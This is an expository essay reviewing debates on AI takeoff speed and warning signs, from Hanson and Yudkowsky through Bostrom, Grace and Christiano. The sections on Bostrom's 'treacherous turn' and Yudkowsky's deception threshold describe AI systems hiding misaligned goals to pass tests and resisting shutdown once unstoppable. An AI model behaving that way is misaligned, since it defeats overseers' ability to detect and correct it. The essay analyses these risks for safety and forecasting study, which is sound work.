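Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson the view that returns slightly above break-even produce exponential growth, roughly like the world economy's so far. In this scenario, the first AIs are expensive and do a small share of the world's mental work, and that share grows as they get cheaper. The economy eventually takes between a month and a year to double, which gives people "some chance to react".

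With high returns, an AI improves itself rapidly using software and whatever computers it can get, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. The time each round of improvement takes can matter as much as how much it adds, as Fermi's reactor illustrates. The reactor needed the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerge only after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting them, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

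Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence against a fizzle. If each step up in intelligence required exponentially more design work, evolution should have needed far longer for the later steps. But the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". In a note on the paper, he added that the growth of human ancestors' brains suggests that extra brain tissue became more worthwhile, presumably because the wiring had improved. He cautioned that this growth does not directly show how much intelligence the extra tissue adds.

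The evolutionary evidence suggests that evolution met no major barrier between apes and people. It is weaker evidence about progress above human level, or about progress by engineers, who may find the easy improvements first and then slow down. Yudkowsky replied that human thinking has many visible flaws, so a designer could get well past human level just by fixing them. Hanson was not convinced, and said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

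Yudkowsky found evidence for both sides in chess. When an unchanged chess program gets exponentially more computing power, the number of moves it can look ahead grows only linearly, and so does its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. This linear growth looks like the fizzle. But chess programs had recently improved much faster than the hardware, so holding the software constant leaves out most of the progress.

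*Hard Takeoff* had already argued that poor returns on computing power reflect a crude method. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of possible moves, while Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, relied on patterns that made most of that search unnecessary. People seem to gain chess rating points roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying.

The rating scale also affects how the evidence looks. Each additional 400 Elo points of lead multiplies the expected odds by about ten, so the same record can look like diminishing returns in points and steady compounding in odds. Neither measure shows whether a better chess program is better at writing chess programs, which Deep Blue could not do at all. Chess can therefore show how performance responds to investment, but not what happens when gains in performance are used to produce further gains. Yudkowsky also noted that the rapid software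 gains came particularly after programmers began publishing their source code, which supports Hanson's view that sharing drives progress.

Hanson objected more generally that economies contain many loops in which one kind of growth speeds another, yet total growth has usually been exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. If a modeller picks two quantities that accelerate each other and leaves out diminishing returns, the equations can easily reach infinity, as Solomonoff's did. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that rapid self-improvement would not be enough to produce a single dominant AI, because self-improvement would also have to be the fastest route available. A project that could advance faster by buying ideas and tools from others would remain part of the economy. A post on the economics blog Econlib agreed with Hanson that any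 superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but doubted that one would arrive at all, since people learn more about the world by observing it than by imagining it.

Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. He thought people could perhaps learn whether an explosion was likely, but not when it would happen.

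### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described how people could respond at each of three speeds of takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades, giving political institutions time to adapt. A moderate one would last months or years, leaving some room to respond but little time to build new institutions. A fast one would be over within days, so people would have to rely on whatever they had prepared. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was improbable. He measured takeoff only from the arrival of human-level AI, so even a fast one could follow decades of weaker AI in public use.

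He explained the speed with a ratio, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes as:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence and t is time. O is "optimization power", the effort going into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes partly from human researchers and partly from the system itself, so it rises as the system gets smarter. Bostrom gave no units for these quantities, so the formula is a way to organise an argument and cannot be used by itself to predict a date.

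An example with invented numbers shows how strongly growth in intelligence depends on recalcitrance. A system starts with intelligence I = 1. Its researchers supply 10 units of effort and the system supplies I units, so O = 10 + I. If R stays at 10, intelligence initially grows at 11/10, or 1.1 units a year. The table compares this case with one in which improvement gets harder as the system gets smarter, and one in which it gets easier.

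| Recalcitrance (R) | Growth per year at the start | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises: 10 + I | 1.0 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Constant: 10 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 45.2 |
| Falls: 100/(10 + I) | 1.2 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 |

At intelligence 10, the system contributes as much effort as its researchers. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which the system's own contribution dominates. After one year, the three systems have reached 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, and an observer with imprecise measurements could hardly tell them apart. But the third goes from 100 to 1,000 in about ten months, while the first takes nine centuries. Years of experience with a weak system might therefore reveal little about how fast later progress would be, unless people also measured whether improvement was getting harder.

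### Benthall's case for high recalcitrance

Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that recalcitrance would probably be high enough to prevent an explosion. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as in the table's first row, growth is linear instead of exponential. This could plausibly happen because a system makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search longer for each new one.

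Benthall tested the idea on prediction, which he took to be part of intelligence in any field. He modelled a machine that starts with initial beliefs, called a prior, and updates them by the rules of probability as data arrive. It could improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy:** it could calculate its updates more exactly, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
- **Speed:** it could use faster algorithms, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
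- **Prior:** it could start from better initial beliefs, but a prior is by definition whatever the machine has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
- **Data:** it could learn from more informative evidence, but it has to get this from the outside world.

He concluded that a machine cannot get far by rewriting its own algorithms, and needs better hardware and data instead. He suggested that people worried about AI should focus on who can collect and store data. If he is right, outsiders could watch for large purchases of chips and data, which are harder to hide than changes to a program.

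The argument works best against a machine that has access only to its own code. It does not show how far today's systems are from the limits of accuracy and speed, and limits far above human ability would not prevent an explosion from passing human level. The point about priors is also weaker when an AI designs a successor, since it can use everything it has learned to choose the successor's starting assumptions. Hardware and data remain constraints, but in Yudkowsky's scenario the AI acquires more computers. Some systems can also generate their own data. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone by playing against itself. Self-play is much less useful when a system can check its answers only by running a slow experiment.

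### Large trained networks

The AI that companies sold in the 2020s was unlike what either Hanson or Yudkowsky had described. Developers train a large neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data, then charge customers to use it over the internet. In 2008, Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. His claim now looks badly wrong. But in the same exchange he said that any successful AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content, and today's AI does so by training on human writing. He was right that content mattered, but wrong to think that something like Cyc might be needed to supply it.

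Yudkowsky rejected Cyc because he thought intelligence was about being able to learn, and he doubted that one humanlike skill could exist without many others. General-purpose models support both views, since the same network can write code, translate and answer medical questions. He was less right about how to build AI, since he disapproved of doing so without understanding how it works and said he was "emphatically" not using neural networks. He later acknowledged that such systems had become general much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

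Hanson's predictions about trade and imitation held up better. Most leading developers have settled on similar architectures, and they learn from one another's papers, staff and products. As Yudkowsky expected, they cannot easily move what one network has learned directly into one with a different architecture, but they can train a new model on an older model's answers. Customers can buy the finished work, so they don't need to exchange parts of minds. This is roughly the busy commercial period that Hanson's view implied, though he imagined more specialised systems, and training costs have concentrated the strongest models in a few companies.

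Self-rewriting has also turned out to be less direct than Yudkowsky imagined. A network's abilities lie mostly in billions of learned numbers, which neither its developers nor the network can edit like ordinary source code. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* predicted this, and added that an AI might still build a better successor even if it couldn't improve itself. Today, a substantially better model usually requires a new training run, which takes months of work and a lot of hardware. This makes an explosion that happens over a weekend in a basement much less plausible than one spread over several generations of models inside a large company.

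The path that Yudkowsky considered possible but unlikely is close to what has happened so far. Human researchers improved general systems through many levels of ability, and people found these systems useful well before any of them could run AI research alone. By his own standard, this counts somewhat against his theory, but it does not refute his claim about the threshold. He expected the explosion to begin when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, and in 2026 the leading systems were helping with that work but not yet doing all of it.

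## 2012 to 2021: would people recognise a warning?

Even if weaker AI is useful and anyone can buy it for years, as Hanson expected, people still have to work out what it implies about stronger AI early enough to act. Between 2012 and 2021, several writers asked whether they would. Some thought people would learn enough by living with imperfect machines. Others thought experience with weak AI could start a race, make people overconfident, or give them warning signs that they would argue about until it was too late.

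### Annoying machines before dangerous ones

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), who had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thought superintelligence could not take the world by surprise. He compared people who fear it to screenwriters who add one invention to an otherwise unchanged world. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper, and in *Blade Runner*, a detective calls an almost perfectly human robot from a coin-operated pay phone. Brooks argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people, the world would already contain many lesser machine intelligences. Arrogant, annoying and grumpy machines would come first, then belligerent ones, and only later murderous ones. He expected challenges along the way, but thought people would adjust both the machines and their surroundings as they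 went.

He had two further reasons for calm. The first was that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are strong and have desires of their own, without proving theorems about them, so experience can apparently substitute for proof. The second was that new machines spread slowly. The US Air Force planned to keep flying bombers from the early 1960s until at least 2040, and new factories still used controllers that imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s. A German research van drove itself 20 kilometres along a motorway in 1987, but self-driving cars were still not in general use thirty years later.

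Slow adoption protects people from machines that can do harm only when they are out in the world, but much less from a model that speeds up AI research inside its developer's data centre. The comparison with horses is limited in a similar way, because no generation of horses was much cleverer than the one before.

Brooks was also badly wrong about timing. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Less than nine years later, models were completing software tasks that take a person twelve hours. Weaker machines did come first, as he predicted, but they improved much faster than he expected, which left less time for the adjustment he was counting on.

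His sequence also assumes that a weak version of a dangerous machine will be mildly unpleasant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had already disputed this in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply to an earlier post by Brooks. The reply explained that Bostrom feared a system that gets very good at planning and science, pursues its goal in unexpected ways, and treats people as resources or competitors. He was not predicting machines that become more human until they resent their owners. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described how the outcome Bostrom feared could happen. A system whose objective covers only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

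A machine with this fault need not go through a grumpy stage. Brooks himself gave the example of web pages that keep advertising flights to someone who has just bought a ticket. He blamed a badly designed evaluation function, the part of a program that scores possible choices, and saw no sign of a capable intelligence. He was right that the adverts are not dangerous, but on Russell's account they have the same kind of fault as the dangerous case. People could therefore live with that fault for years and learn only that it is a nuisance.

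### The Sputnik moment

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik asked whether society would ever come to see AI as important. The public had known the idea of machines that turn against their makers since *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Tomasik suspected that fiction had made the idea easier to dismiss. He still found it hard to imagine mainstream society ignoring the subject forever as AI progressed. He thought awareness might grow gradually, or one event might trigger a surge of interest.

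In February 2015, he added that the publicity had come far sooner than he had imagined. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced concern, and almost every major news outlet had covered the risk. A book and some famous readers had caused this, so public attention can come before people use weak AI. But the public may not have understood the argument. In its reply to Brooks, MIRI complained that most people had probably learned only that "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary".

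Tomasik called his imagined trigger an "AI Sputnik moment". The Soviet satellite Sputnik convinced the public in 1957 that space technology worked, but it also started a space race. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AGI Sputnik moment*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel coined the phrase in 2011 and hoped that such a moment would bring funding to OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.

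Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, defined the moment as an achievement that makes it broadly evident to the public and policy makers that useful human-level AI could arrive in the short to medium term. Like Vinge, they doubted that governments could stop the research after that, because countries that wanted the benefits would continue it. Foreign governments can detect a nuclear test from a distance, but they would struggle to find a secret AI project. A ban that some countries broke might be worse than none, because it would favour developers who cared less about ethics. The one exception they saw was a misleading demonstration with severe technical bottlenecks still ahead, which might give governments time to agree on treaties.

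They thought an earlier ban would fail too, because weak AI would already be too valuable. They could not imagine the US government forcing search engines back to the technology of 1997, or Wall Street firms giving up their trading programs while foreign rivals kept theirs. Officials also could not easily say which programs were steps towards AGI. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests of progress but reached no firm conclusions.

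This is a problem for the hopeful forecast, which requires weak AI to be useful and widely available. The more people use weak AI, the more they lose by restricting it, so they may understand the danger only once they depend on it.

The wiki concludes that people should put more effort into safety research before the moment arrives. Goertzel and Pitt instead wanted AGI and the theory of its ethics to advance together, starting as soon as possible. They argued that the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022, which would give the ethics time to keep up. They were building an AGI system themselves, so this advice suited them. It also works only if progress stays slow, and Goertzel hoped that an impressive demonstration would attract a lot of money, which could speed progress up.

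### Smarter means safer

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how a long and public gradual phase could teach people the wrong lesson. His argument runs as follows:

1. Companies and armies put moderately capable AI into vehicles, industrial robots and drones. Some of these machines kill people by accident.
2. Investigators find that the AI misjudged the situation. Engineers give the next version better judgment, and accidents become rarer.
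3. This happens again and again. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, and those who predicted disaster lose credibility. Meanwhile, industries and careers come to depend on the technology.
4. A developer builds a much more general system and tests it in isolation. It cooperates, so the developer gives it more freedom, and it behaves better still as it gets smarter.
5. The system has been cooperating because it was weak and its developers could have shut it down. Once nobody can stop it, it pursues its own goals.

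Bostrom called the last step the "treacherous turn". People in his story reasonably believe that smarter AI is safer, because for years this is true. Greater intelligence prevents accidents caused by poor judgment. But if a system's goals differ from its developers' goals, greater intelligence also makes it better at hiding the difference.

Passing tests is evidence of a system's honesty only to the extent that a dishonest system would have failed them. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is only pretending to be honest, and that an honest system passes every test. If a pretender also passes every test, the observer's estimate should still be 10 percent after a thousand passes. If a pretender has a 1 percent chance of failing each test, a hundred passes should lower the estimate to about 4 percent.

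Bostrom added that the turn does not require pretence. His example was an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best it can do is give helpful answers. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. Its goal has not changed, and it was not hiding anything when it passed the earlier tests.

People are reassured by good behaviour. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett reported spending dozens of hours testing GPT-4 and finding it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans, even in strange thought experiments that it had probably never seen in training. He took this as the strongest available evidence that making AI share human values will be fairly easy. His tests are evidence that an AI can understand what people mean by good conduct, but much weaker evidence of what a stronger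 system would do when it no longer needed anyone's approval.

The weak point in Bostrom's story is its jump from honest mistakes to successful deception. If abilities grow gradually, some systems should try to deceive people before they are good at it, and developers would catch some of them. People could then learn the right lesson from a gradual phase after all, if developers report these failures instead of just training the next system until the visible symptoms disappear.

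### Smoke under the door

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, from a fire alarm, which is a milestone that people widely agree means human-level AI is near. In October 2017, Yudkowsky predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there would never be such a milestone.

He began with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke came into the room. According to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, students on their own noticed the smoke after about five seconds, and 75 percent of them reported it within four minutes. In groups of three, it took more than twenty seconds for anyone to notice, and only 12 percent of the groups had reported the smoke after four minutes. Five of the eight groups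 never reported it. If three people each had an independent 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one of them would do so about 98 percent of the time. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 percent of the students reported it.

The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person stays calm while checking the others, who are also staying calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm solves this social problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. It works even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke is.

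He gave several reasons why AI would have no such alarm. Even the people about to make a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. People outside the leading project know less than those inside it, and they tend to judge how far away something is by how hard it feels with today's tools, even though the tools improve quickly. Yudkowsky collected estimates in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything that the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.

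He also doubted that confident forecasts had much basis. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in language. The best result on that test was then between 50 and 60 percent. Within months, a new method had reached about 70 percent.

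A survey of 352 researchers seemed to confirm his doubts. Those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave an even chance of it happening within 121 years, while those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply gave an even chance within only 44 years. One commenter suggested that the first group had already given dates for several individual jobs and then felt obliged to choose a later date for all occupations. This would explain the gap, but it would not make the forecasts more trustworthy.

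Yudkowsky accepted that there would be signs of approaching AGI, but thought people would always be able to argue about them. AI's first impressive feats will tend to be ones that turn out to be easier than people thought. When Deep Blue won at chess, researchers learned mostly that chess did not need general intelligence. AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016, used more general methods, but nobody could show whether this meant AGI was ten or fifty years away.

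This part of the prediction has held up well. People once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, and *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI achieved all of them without most people drawing that conclusion. It gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, and AI has since achieved that too. In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies' systems had scored 100 percent.

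Yudkowsky was less accurate about what respected people would say. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep publishing articles against alarmism until the last necessary advance was about to happen. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was publicly warning that nobody was prepared for recursive self-improvement. Either that last advance is very near, or voicing concern became acceptable earlier than he predicted.

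His most pessimistic claim was the "law of continued failure". If a country is careless enough to secure every bank account with a nine-digit number, he wrote, it will not become competent after someone leaks a hundred million of them. By the same reasoning, institutions that ignore a danger thirty years off will mishandle a sign that it may be five years off. If this were always true, no gradual phase could help, but institutions have responded to some dangers they had previously ignored.

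### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), who founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, agreed that people under-react when others are watching, but disputed that they need an alarm to escape, even from a fire. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed put while a smoke alarm rang. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thought alarms work mostly by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or giving someone in authority a reason to order everyone out.

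In her experience, concern builds in small steps. Someone asks casually whether anyone else can smell something. Another person says yes, a third gets up to look, and the group becomes either more worried or less. She thought societies behave similarly. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer and investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and bans on the responsible chemicals followed. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA after a few of them raised concerns, though other scientists objected until the end. No single event made everyone agree in either case. AI seemed to be following the same path, since the median machine-learning researcher in a survey she helped run gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

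Other evidence also suggests that the smoke experiment does not describe all emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid cites a study of video footage from three places, in which bystanders intervened in about 90 percent of real public conflicts and were most likely to do so in larger crowds. But a fight is easy to recognise, whereas the participants who stayed silent in Latané and Darley's experiment said afterwards that they had taken the smoke from the vent for steam, smog or even a "truth gas". AI's warning signs have mostly been ambiguous too.

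The cases in Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* show that an alarm is not necessary, but she chose them from memory, and they don't show how often societies act in time. People in those cases also had years to argue. Grace admitted in a note that she expected the coordinated response to AI to come too late. In the essay's discussion, one reader replied that if alarms hardly ever occur naturally, that is bad news, because nothing then creates the shared knowledge that people need.

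Real fire alarms had to be built, so Grace suggested building one for AI. People could choose measurable thresholds before anyone has a reason to feel embarrassed, and get respected institutions to agree in advance on what to do when AI crosses them. Similarly, a dean who has written a university's evacuation rule doesn't have to look frightened each time the alarm rings. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had made the related point that people respond to alarms partly because they have practised since childhood.

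### Would more time help?

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had proposed similar thresholds, which he called "canaries" after the birds that warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that canaries are useful only if there is ample time between their collapse and AGI, so even a clear threshold could come too late.

If the gradual phase lasts twenty years instead of two, Brooks's and Grace's arguments become much stronger, because people need time to notice a problem, argue about it and adjust. For Goertzel and Pitt, it matters whether the extra years come before or after the Sputnik moment. Governments can use the years after it to negotiate, but in the years before it people mostly become more dependent on AI.

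A longer phase would not weaken Bostrom's argument. Twenty years of good behaviour would reassure people more than two, but if the system were pretending well, the extra years would give them no better reason to trust it. Extra time helps against his scenario only if researchers use it to find ways to check what a system is trying to do without relying on its behaviour. Yudkowsky's argument hardly depends on the length of the phase either. People in the third year would not know whether the phase had seventeen years left or a few months, and they could dispute each new sign just as before.

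Gopal Sarma argued in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) that a slow transition could be worse than a fast one. Sarma thought the phrase "intelligence explosion" encourages people to confuse the speed of takeoff with the speed of change in the world. Sarma reasoned that if developers have designed the first self-improving systems to act reliably on human values, smarter systems will act with more knowledge, foresight and skill. A hard takeoff would therefore disrupt the world less than a soft one, in which less capable systems would be making the changes for months or years.

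Sarma stated clearly that his conclusion depends on that condition. He also acknowledged that a soft takeoff may let people intervene if the first systems have flaws. A slow takeoff would mean some years of clumsier change if the design is right, but a fast one would remove the chance to fix a design that is wrong. Developers would need to be very sure of their design beforehand to prefer the fast one. Much of their evidence would come from testing weaker systems, and Bostrom thought such evidence could mislead them.

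## 2018 to 2021: Christiano, Yudkowsky and testable predictions

People can learn little from weaker AI if it does nothing important. In February 2018, Paul Christiano argued in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that weaker systems would transform the world before anyone built very powerful ones. He pictured a world "where everything is already going crazy". As he understood them, people who expected a fast takeoff pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that one developer was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

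He argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, so it usually comes first, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. These premises support two of the hopeful forecast's conditions, that weaker systems come first and that they are useful, but they don't show who would be able to use those systems.

The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out a drawback of the extra warning. If Christiano is right, nobody will be in overall control, because the outcome will depend on many companies and states competing with one another. In a fast takeoff, a developer who had already worked out how to make AI safe could use that method without persuading anyone else.

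### Doubling in four years or in one

Christiano gave a testable definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles within a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output currently doubles about every 25 years. When he wrote the essay, he thought there was about a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff, in which output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling.

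In a later comment on the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he used a simple model to show what the test depends on. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1 and hold it constant. If AI output starts the year at A and grows by a factor of g, total output goes from 1 + A to 1 + gA. It doubles within the year if

1 + gA = 2(1 + A), which gives A = 1/(g − 2)

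If AI output triples every year, A is 1, so the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 as much, so total output has grown from about 1.01 to 2. That is just short of a doubling, but human output would also have grown, and growth of about a third of a percent a year is enough to make up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow.

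If AI output grows tenfold every year, A is 1/8, so the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces an eighth as much as people do. By then, total output has grown by only 12.5 percent over the previous four years. Adding ordinary growth in human output would still not make that a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

The table shows how total output would grow in each year, with human output still constant.

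| Yearly growth of AI output | Four years before the doubling year | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | Doubling year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Fivefold | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Tenfold | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 100% |

Economists would see two or three very unusual years before the doubling with threefold growth, and one with tenfold growth. AI improves at a steady rate in every row, which supports the post's main point that steady progress in AI can still look sudden in economic statistics.

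Christiano thought that the output of general AI was already growing more than threefold a year when he wrote the comment. Under the simple model, that growth would imply a fast takeoff, but he expected several things to slow it down. People and AI would complement each other for a while, producing more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. AI might handle short tasks, for example, while people managed long projects. Factories and computers would grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers. Investment in AI had also been rising very fast, and could not keep rising at that rate once companies were spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

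Other considerations pointed towards a faster takeoff. Most AIs might work on AI research, which only a tiny minority of people do. Progress could then speed up when AI matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched the work of billions. One reader thought people and AI would complement each other so little that forecasters could ignore the effect.

Christiano had by then raised his probability of a fast takeoff to between 40 and 50 percent. His view had changed less than this suggests, because almost all of that probability was on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10 percent to the kind of sudden leap Yudkowsky's side had in mind. Two takeoffs just on either side of the boundary would give people nearly the same warning, so the yearly growth figures are a better guide to preparation time than the labels "slow" and "fast".

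### Chimpanzees and bombs

Christiano thought that the history of technology strongly supported his argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said that he would be fairly convinced of a fast takeoff if the case for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as it had been for nuclear weapons. Whether nuclear weapons are an exception depends on the measure. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, they delivered about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram at once, but they do not clearly seem to have improved the cost-effectiveness of explosives. They were revolutionary for an air force limited by weight, but perhaps much less so for one concerned only with the cost of destruction.

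Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view. Chimpanzees have brains broadly like ours but nothing close to a tenth of our effect on the world. If a slightly worse AI is to a powerful AI as a chimpanzee is to a person, the weaker AI will be nearly useless, and the powerful one will seem to appear suddenly. The two lineages separated about seven million years ago, a short time in the history of animals. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* calculates that if the history of AI research matched the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, those seven million years would correspond to about one year, though it calls the comparison "very forced".

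Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, and that science or technology would hardly have helped with that. Small changes might therefore have made them much better at science, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. AI companies want useful products, so they would make any easy improvement as soon as they found it. The blog post compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once somebody noticed, but few companies leave such an obvious gap for long.

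In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in an online chat and then debated it with Christiano. He argued that evolution did not select humans for building nuclear power stations either, but for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and that the resulting brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. A few genetic changes had therefore brought a huge range of abilities at once. He thought that AI researchers could come across a similar design, whether or not they were aiming for useful products.

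Yudkowsky is right that human evolution shows such a jump is possible, but it does not show that engineers will reach that design before they find less general but still valuable ones. The models companies have sold since the early 2020s fit Christiano's reply, though a further discovery could still make much more general systems possible.

### Precursors that do not matter

Yudkowsky mostly accepted that worse versions would come first, but he doubted that they would have much effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but the prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed. An hour before Fermi's reactor became critical, it was almost critical but had no practical use as a power source. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods of working out the shapes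 of proteins. Yudkowsky argued that historians can always find a precursor afterwards, even if nobody at the time had reason to care about it.

He thought deception had such a threshold too, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. An AI's ability to hide what it is doing might improve smoothly, but its behaviour would change suddenly once it could hide all of it instead of 95 percent.

Regulation could have a similar effect. Yudkowsky noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. An AI that designed one in an hour would therefore change little. He also suggested that AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car, because the car needs government approval. He expected world output to keep growing by about 5 percent a year until such a catastrophe.

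These examples work best for a technology with one job and one threshold, such as getting off the ground. General AI has thousands of possible jobs, and poor work is still useful in many of them. Tourists in the 1990s used the online translator Babel Fish despite its bad translations. If the thresholds for different jobs are spread out, total usefulness will rise fairly smoothly even if AI becomes useful for each job quite suddenly. Yudkowsky's argument requires the most important thresholds either to lie close together or to depend on one missing ability. He believed the second, as he had in his debate with Hanson.

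They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano thought that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was excellent at it, so the feedback would build up gradually. Yudkowsky objected to assuming that familiar trends would keep their usual pace during this process. Computer chips might double in performance every year and a half when human engineers work on them, but minds running a million times faster could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so there would be no reason to expect the next doubling to take another year and a half. This is a good reason not to project human trends past the point where such minds take over the work, but it does not show that AI would skip the stage at which it makes researchers only somewhat faster.

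Yudkowsky also questioned whether visible change would make people act sensibly. Christiano had written that before incredibly powerful AI emerged, everyone would probably already be "freaking out". Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which had frightened everyone. Regulators had still kept to their slow procedures, and rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories once they had doses for themselves. If Yudkowsky is right, people could fail to use the time they have to prepare, even if Christiano is right about output.

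### How often technology jumps

Both men chose the precedents that suited them, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes the result as a game of tennis with analogies. Grace's group, AI Impacts, tried to count precedents more systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends from 21 case studies. The researchers extended each trend along a straight line or an exponential curve and looked for sudden departures. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and called jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and jumps of 100 years or more "large".

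Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one moderate or large jump, and fifteen had a large one. The researchers found 88 such jumps in all, 39 of them large. Many occurred in trends that were unclear to begin with, so Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, separated out the "robust" cases, in which progress clearly broke with the past. Only ten events produced large robust jumps, including the building of the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC. Another five produced robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years. Grace warned that much of the data was unreliable and that many of the judgements could change in detail.

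The researchers had also looked for trends where they already suspected a jump, so AI Impacts describes the resulting rate as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a broader sample of 50 technologies and found apparent big jumps in 12. Its author guessed that a third of these would survive closer study, leaving 4 of the 50, or 8 percent, and thought even that might be too high.

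This evidence supports Christiano's view that technologies usually improve without sudden jumps. It is weaker evidence that takeoff will be slow, because AI output that grew tenfold every year would stay on its trend and still be a fast takeoff by his definition. It also matters which trend people measure. Yudkowsky's main worry was that AI could make steady progress on technical measures while its effect on the world changed suddenly, and most people would not know beforehand which measure to watch.

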